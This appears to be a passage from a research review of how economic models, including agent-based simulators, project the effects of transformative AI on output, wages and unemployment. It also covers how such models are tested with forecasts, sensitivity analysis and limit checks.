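In the extreme scenario, output is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but total wages are almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP could restore cognitive workers' lost income. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027. Agents who forecast only from past data could therefore have nearly the same expectations in 2027 whether growth was going to be 2 or 15 per cent.

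With the same technology, unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how fast cognitive wages fall towards the level at which everyone could find work. In the main version, half of the gap between the current wage and that level closes each year. If wages adjust at once, only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their wage is 42 per cent lower than without AI. If half of the gap takes about seven years to close, 24 per cent are unemployed, and those still in work earn 3 per cent more than without AI.

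The evidence doesn't settle which speed is right. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests slow adjustment, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value partly because pay cuts became common in the crises of 2009 and 2020, so a large shock might make wages more flexible. CrashLab limits wage cuts to 1.8 per cent a year, which rules out this flexibility and probably puts the simulator towards the high-unemployment end of the range.

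Wages also depend on how fast the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9 per cent lower than without AI if capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30 per cent higher if unlimited capital is available at the old rate of return.

Korinek and colleagues leave out sticky prices and the effect of lost wages on demand, so layoffs can't cause further layoffs. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, lists criticisms from outside economists. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others noted that the model does not follow individual workers, as an agent-based model could. In the published model, everyone who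 changes occupation immediately earns the new occupation's full wage.

### AI that learns from the workers it replaces

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, predict much larger job losses in the long run. In their model, AI learns from people at work and makes them more productive, but as it improves, employers get more chances to replace them. At each chance, the firm and the worker renegotiate the wage, and AI takes the job if no wage suits both. In the main calibration, employment falls by 23 per cent, with about half of the losses in the first five years. The abstract reports a threefold productivity gain, and the detailed figure is a rise of 366 per cent.

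The long-run employment figure comes from one short equation:

growth of AI capability = 0.632 × employed share − 0.462

In the model, AI learns from workers at a rate of 0.632 and deteriorates at a rate of 0.462. As people lose their jobs, AI has fewer workers to learn from, and its capability stops growing when the employed share falls to 0.462 / 0.632, or 73 per cent. Employment starts at 95 per cent, so this point is reached when 23 per cent of the initial jobs have been lost.

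The result is very sensitive to the assumed learning speed. Wang and Wong derived that speed from a setting that controls how much a machine-learning model changes in each training step. The setting doesn't measure how much an AI system learns from an hour of someone's work, and the values they cite for it range from a tenth of the one they chose to ten times as much. If the learning speed were twice as high, long-run employment under the same equation would be 37 per cent. If it were half as high, AI capability would shrink even if everyone had a job. The equation would no longer apply if AI learned from its own research, because it would not need workers to learn from.

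One check on the model is also weaker than it looks, because it compares an annual growth rate with a total increase. Output in Wang and Wong's model grows by about 7 per cent a year and doubles within a decade. They present this growth figure as a match for a Goldman Sachs forecast, which they describe in their introduction as AI adding 7 per cent to world GDP in total.

The model is more useful for what it shows about foresight. Its firms and workers have perfect foresight, but under some other parameter values they could still end up in different futures. If firms expect AI to improve quickly, they hire more people, AI learns from those people, and it improves as expected, whereas lower expectations lead to less hiring and slower improvement. A modeller therefore can't always work out what agents will expect by assuming perfect foresight. An agent-based model with a learning rule would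 at least show how they came to expect one future rather than another.

### Firms that decide in seconds

AI could also change how often firms make decisions. CrashLab's *How It Works* predicts that AI will run entire companies on behalf of human owners, but firms in CrashLab make decisions once a month. If an AI-run firm applied the 3 per cent pricing rule once a minute, its price would be halfway to the target in 23 minutes instead of 23 months.

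Faster decisions are not necessarily better. Suppose a firm moves its sales forecast halfway towards actual sales every minute, but its customers shop once a week. After ten minutes without a sale, the forecast has fallen by 99.9 per cent, and the firm might cancel its orders even though demand has not changed. A capable AI manager would avoid this mistake, but a modeller who only sped up the old forecasting rule would create a crash in the model.

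Most of the economy would also remain much slower than such a firm. People need months to find a job or learn a new occupation, chip plants take about two years to build, and laws can take longer. In CrashLab, the government is unusually quick. Once its emergency hiring starts, it hires a fifth of the excess unemployed every month. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years, which suggests that this is optimistic.

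There is little evidence on how often AI-run firms would change their plans, or whether their owners would let them do so without approval. The modeller therefore has to treat these firms' adjustment speed as unknown.

### Rules that learn and speeds that vary

The simplest way to improve the forecasts is to give each agent several rules and let it use whichever has recently made the smallest errors. When growth has doubled from 8 to 16 per cent, one rule might predict another 16 per cent and another might predict a further doubling to 32. The second rule is more accurate as long as growth keeps doubling but fails badly when growth stops, so agents would switch again after a costly mistake. Households could start with beliefs as varied as those in the survey and revise them as they learned more.

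Moll suggests two other approaches. In least-squares learning, agents re-estimate a forecasting equation whenever new data arrive. In reinforcement learning, they try different actions and repeat those that worked well. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024), for example, puts learning agents into a simulated economy. Reinforcement learning usually takes many attempts, but real firms will go through this transition only once. Simulated firms trained on thousands of runs of the same transition would know what was coming, and the unrealistic foresight would return. Training them on many different transitions would reduce the problem.

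Agents also need to act at different intervals. An AI-run firm might change prices every hour, a household might shop every week, and an employer might review pay once a year. A modeller who changes these intervals has to convert the adjustment speeds too. A price that closes 3 per cent of the gap to its target each month should close about 0.1 per cent each day. Leaving the figure at 3 per cent would make prices adjust about thirty times as fast. A useful check is to halve every period, convert the speeds, and see whether the results stay roughly the same.

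Adjustment speeds could also depend on the size of the shock. A firm may ignore a 2 per cent fall in its costs for a year but cut its price within weeks if its costs halve and a competitor cuts its price first. A model in which firms close a fixed fraction of the gap can't represent this. In CrashLab, for example, firms close 3 per cent of the gap whether it is large or small.

Where evidence is weak, modellers should vary the speeds of prices, wages, hiring and firing together, because the effect of one depends on the others. Gualdi and colleagues recommend mapping where a model switches between low and high unemployment before fitting it to data. For transformative AI, the map would have to cover the transition as well as the final state. The larger model they studied takes about 100 periods to settle, which is 25 years if each period is a quarter, and automation might be over by then.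 *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) applies sensitivity analysis to the path of an agent-based economy, and modellers need this kind of test for adjustment speeds.

If unemployment rises sharply at every plausible combination of adjustment speeds, the modeller has good reason to attribute the rise to automation. If it rises only when firms fire quickly and cut prices slowly, the prediction depends on how real firms would behave when their costs collapse, and data from calm years provide little evidence about that.

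## Testing a model against an economy that has never existed

The main evidence for trusting agent-based models still comes from calm years. Most modellers used to check only whether a simulation reproduced stylised facts. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* recounts that some now also produce forecasts, which are sometimes as good as those of standard models or better. These checks help in judging how well a model represents next year's economy, but much less in judging how well it represents an automated one.

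### How agent-based models earn trust

*A complexity view on the future of work* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) lists about thirty stylised facts that the multi-sector Keynes-plus-Schumpeter model reproduces. In the model's simulations, as in real economies, a few firms are very large, firms invest in bursts, and unemployment rises in recessions. Reproducing these facts is a weak test, because a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can produce almost any pattern.

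Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, attempted a harder test. They simulated Austria with one agent for each person and registered business, several million in all. Most parameters come directly from official statistics. In the version for late 2010, for example, households spend 94 per cent of their disposable income on consumption, and firms pay out 78 per cent of their profits. Input-output tables determine how much labour, machinery and material each of 62 industries needs per unit of output. The simulated economy therefore starts with exactly the GDP and industry sizes that Austria had in the starting quarter.

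Poledna and colleagues started the model in 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs to forecast up to three years ahead. The table shows the typical error in the GDP forecasts, in per cent.

| | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Standard equilibrium model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
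| Equation using only past GDP growth | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Equations linking eight economic series | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |

The agent-based model's GDP forecasts were not significantly more or less accurate than those of any of the statistical models it was compared with. This was an achievement for a method that critics had dismissed as useless for forecasting. But an equation with no workers, firms or machines did just as well, so the result can't show that the simulated ones behave like real ones.

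The model has the advantage of also forecasting each industry, but the accuracy of those forecasts was mixed. Three years ahead, its errors were 10 per cent smaller than a simple statistical model's in construction, but 65 per cent larger in information and communication, which includes software.

The model is now available as BeforeIT, open-source software developed mainly at the Bank of Italy. *BeforeIT.jl* compares one variant's one-year-ahead forecasts for many EU countries with those of a simple statistical equation. The agent-based model forecast investment better in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the equation tended to forecast GDP and inflation better.

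A newer model combines household behaviour learned from survey data with a conventional model of the economy. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, report that its forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 2 or 3 per cent a year, a forecast of no change would miss by only that much. Sudden turns such as the 2020 pandemic were harder to predict.

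### Why the record does not carry over

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor described several regularities of long-run growth. Output per worker grows at a fairly steady rate, and workers and owners of capital receive fairly constant shares of income. Economists have treated these as facts that a good growth model should reproduce. Transformative AI would end both patterns, so a model that represented it correctly would fail this test.

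Many of the facts on Dosi and colleagues' list would make no sense in an economy without jobs. They include how long people stay unemployed, how wage growth varies between workers, and how vacancies fall as unemployment rises.

A different problem with the Austrian model is that its growth comes from expectations rather than technology. Its firms estimate growth from past output and plan to raise production by that amount. If they can get enough workers, machines and credit, the forecast comes true. This is a reasonable way to project growth for three years, but better AI would not speed up the simulated economy unless the modeller also changed its production function.

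Even a model with the right mechanisms could pass every historical test and still be badly wrong about AI. For example, two economies in which workers at first receive 60 per cent of income might differ only in the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, which is 0.6 in one and 1.5 in the other. If machinery per worker grows by 2 per cent a year for twenty years, output per worker rises by 16 per cent with the lower elasticity and 18 per cent with the higher one. That gap is smaller than the typical error of a three-year forecast. With 1,000 times as much machinery per worker, output per worker rises to 2.1 times its original level with the lower elasticity and 97 times with the higher one.

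The labour share after the twenty years would also differ, at 66 per cent with the lower elasticity and 57 per cent with the higher one. But a modeller can explain away either change by assuming that new technology favoured machines or workers.

### What sensitivity analysis can find

If data can't determine a parameter, modellers can at least test how much it affects the results. Dosi and colleagues tested 93 parameters and starting values in the Keynes-plus-Schumpeter model. They began by changing one at a time, along ten different paths through the possible values, and ran the model three times for each combination. In these 2,820 runs, 64 of the 93 had a statistically significant effect.

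Testing every combination of parameter values would have taken too long, so the researchers built a meta-model, a statistical approximation that estimates the result of a new combination from the results of nearby ones. They used it to calculate how much of the variation in each outcome came from each parameter.

The most influential parameter for unemployment was how quickly customers move to more competitive firms, which accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation. A productivity setting for machine makers accounted for 15 per cent, the number of job applications each unemployed person sends for 14 per cent, and the limit on how fast firms can add machines for 13 per cent. The largest improvement one discovery can bring accounted for just under 10 per cent.

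This kind of analysis can reveal links that nobody designed. The rate at which firms dismiss workers, for example, depended mostly on how many unsold goods firms like to keep in stock and how many applications unemployed people send. Researchers can also use it to decide which numbers are most worth measuring.

Dosi and colleagues conclude that market concentration affects unemployment far more than technology does, but their figures only weakly support this. Three of the ten most influential parameters for unemployment describe technology, and together they account for about 29 per cent of the variation, more than the competition parameter does. The meta-model is also unreliable at extreme parameter values, predicting unemployment of up to 110 per cent when competition is fierce and unemployed people send few applications. Even at the standard settings, its 95 per cent interval for unemployment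 runs from −13 to 40 per cent, so it is better suited to ranking parameters than to predicting unemployment.

The ranges matter even more for transformative AI. Dosi and colleagues let the largest possible improvement from one discovery vary between 10 and 30 per cent. If each period is a quarter, four improvements of 30 per cent would not quite triple productivity in a year. People also built all the machines in every run. None of the 93 settings could change that, so the runs could not show what happens when machines build machines. Wossnig's 1,150 runs could not test the model's closure for the same reason.

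A modeller has to change the rules to test a mechanism. Dosi and colleagues replaced the "Fordist" labour market in their model with a competitive one. Wages then responded more to unemployment and followed productivity only partly, and profitable firms could also dismiss workers. Average unemployment rose from 7 to 22 per cent.

### Five limit tests

Nobody can compare a simulated automated economy with a real one. But in some extreme cases, simple arithmetic shows what a model should produce given its assumptions.

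In the **zero-workers test**, the modeller removes all the workers but leaves the machines, AI labour, compute and energy. Output should stay above zero without exceeding what the machines can make, and prices should cover the cost of machines and compute. If the modeller then removes the machines too, output should fall to zero. The Austrian model fails this test because every industry in it needs a fixed amount of labour per unit of output.

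**Machines that build machines.** In this test, machines build new machines and no other input is scarce. With the earlier example's investment share of 60 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, growth should settle at 15 per cent a year. If new machines take an extra year to arrive, it should settle at about 13 per cent. Adding a fixed supply of land should make growth slow and eventually stop.

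Suppose machine capability doubles every three months, and each doubling also doubles effective machinery. Machines do half of all tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.6, and the economy starts with equal amounts of effective labour and effective machinery. After two years, capability is 256 times its starting level, but output should be only about 2.7 times as high as at the start, and it should never exceed 2.8 times. If simulated output exceeds that limit, the model has lost the bottleneck that human tasks should create. If output falls, the modeller should check whether the cause is weak demand or just agents' forecasts lagging behind.

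**AI-owned capital.** This test uses the same fully automated economy as the test of machines that reproduce. AI systems start with 10 per cent of the machines and reinvest everything they earn. People start with the rest and invest 60 per cent of their income. After twenty years, the AI systems should own half of all machines. If both groups invested the same share of their income, total output should not depend on who owned the machines.

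In all of these tests, the deposits that households, firms and AI owners hold should equal what banks owe them. Total output should also be the same whether the modeller adds up production, incomes or spending. One of BeforeIT's automated tests checks that GDP equals total spending after every simulated quarter.

A model's accounts can balance even when its results are implausible, as BeforeIT's developers showed by accident. In a demonstration of the software, they let an algorithm adjust 17 tax, household and banking parameters to raise GDP growth. It found settings that made GDP grow by about 122 per cent in one quarter. Some of this growth may have come from lowering the starting level of GDP, since starting 30 per cent lower was penalised only as much as losing nine percentage points of growth. Still, no real government could double GDP in three months by changing taxes and bank rules.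 A search for good AI policies with such a model needs limits that rule out results like this.

### Comparing different kinds of model

Another way to test a model is to compare it with models built on different assumptions. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) describes an equilibrium model that divides the world into 17 regions. It follows people of different ages and skills as they work, save and retire. Firms in each region adopt more automated production methods when these are profitable.

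*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses the model at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In its main scenario, the American labour share falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share of income rises from about 34 to 60 per cent by 2060. American GDP in 2050 is 71 per cent higher than without the change according to the paper's summary, or 75 per cent according to the main text. World GDP is virtually unchanged, according to the summary. American firms automate immediately because labour is expensive and capital is cheap. Their demand for investment raises interest rates everywhere, and China does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046.

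A gain of 75 per cent by 2050 adds only about two percentage points to annual growth, so this scenario represents partial automation. Benzell and Ye planned to study cases where capital receives 90 per cent of income or more, but these conflicted with the government budgets in the model. Some poorer countries lost so much investment that they could not afford their planned welfare payments. Later, growth was so fast that governments collected more tax than they planned to spend.

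The table compares this model with GATE, the model of tasks and job searches by Korinek and colleagues, and two agent-based models. "From within" means the model produces a feature from its agents' decisions, and "imposed" means the modeller or user sets it.

| | Poledna and colleagues | Dosi and colleagues | GATE | Benzell and Ye | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | Absent | From within, with a cap on each discovery | From within | Imposed | Imposed |
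| Spread of new technology | Absent | From within | From within | From within | Imposed |
| Unemployment | From within | From within | Imposed | Absent | From within |
| Shortfalls in demand | From within | From within | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Supply of savings | Imposed | Imposed | From within | From within | Imposed |
| AI systems as owners | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Benzell and Ye's model, the model by Korinek and colleagues, and GATE can all show AI raising output, but they all rule out shortfalls in demand. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence about whether lost wages could cause a slump. If an agent-based model with the same technology also showed output rising, that would be much more informative, because its firms could have been left with unsold goods.

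Differences between models' results can come from their assumptions about technology rather than from how they represent the economy. American growth reaches 15 per cent a year in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, far above anything in Benzell and Ye's scenario for the same years, but the two teams assumed different technology. Very precise projections also call for caution. In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) project that with transformative AI the United States would produce 25.3 per cent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 per cent. Those figures are given to a tenth of a percentage point, but they depend on an assumed path of technology that nobody can know that precisely.

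For a fair comparison, modellers should give each model the same technology. Suppose they put Benzell and Ye's scenario into an agent-based model and American output fell. They could then rerun the model with a rule that investment always absorbs all savings. If output now rose, the difference in how the models treat investment caused the disagreement, and economists should study how investors respond to weak sales. If output still fell, the modellers could next change how wages adjust or how firms hire.

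### The objection that anything is possible

Economists use the phrase "wilderness of bounded rationality" for the objection that modellers can get any result they want, because people can fall short of perfect rationality in countless ways and the modeller has to choose one. Poledna and colleagues narrow the choice with Austrian data. No such data exist for AI-run firms, so the objection is very strong against point forecasts, such as the unemployment rate in year ten.

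This objection is weaker against conditional comparisons. A modeller can run the same economy twice with the same random draws and change only one tax. Many errors affect both runs similarly, so they largely cancel out when the modeller compares the results.

Poledna and colleagues provide some evidence that models can do better when they don't have to predict everything. When they supplied Austria's actual exports, imports and government spending, the agent-based model's three-year error for GDP fell from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Some of this improvement was automatic, because those three items are a large part of GDP. The simple equation's error also fell by half.

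However, comparisons between policies can fail too. Benzell and Ye modelled a basic income of $5,000 a year in the United States. It made the lowest-earning 76 per cent of people better off if an income tax or a consumption tax funded it. If a corporate tax funded it and other countries did not raise theirs, every group was worse off because businesses moved abroad. In a model without foreign countries, businesses could not move abroad, so the corporate tax might look like the best choice.

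We should therefore trust a comparison only if it holds under different closures, adjustment speeds and, ideally, types of model. Wossnig's ranking of taxes by how well they reach the AI licence fee has a good chance of holding, because it depends mainly on who receives the money. A claim that a basic income would prevent a slump is less likely to hold, because some closures rule out slumps by assumption.

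### What data from 2026 can test

Official statistics will arrive too late to help much with a fast transition. BeforeIT's companion software can set up a model of any EU country, but it works reliably only for 2015 to 2023. Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late, so a table of what each industry spent on computing in 2026 may not exist until 2030 or 2031. Until then, modellers will have to estimate this spending from company accounts and the prices of compute and AI services.

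Other evidence from 2026 is already useful for particular parts of a model:

- **Research feedback:** METR's estimate and Anthropic's record of pretraining loss can set the initial pace of AI progress.
- **Supply of compute:** A simulated chip industry's orders, prices and building times should together reproduce the recent growth in the total capacity of Nvidia's chips.
- **Expectations:** The survey by Korinek and colleagues can supply households' starting beliefs.
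- **AI agents:** Payment records from platforms like AITRAP can show whether simulated agents respond to rewards as real ones do, though so far only on a tiny scale.

Modellers could also publish forecasts for 2027 now, covering chip orders, the price of AI services and wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. If a model predicted chip orders well but wages badly, that would be some evidence for its investment rules, but its model of the labour market would need more work. These forecasts would test models only on the early stages of automation.
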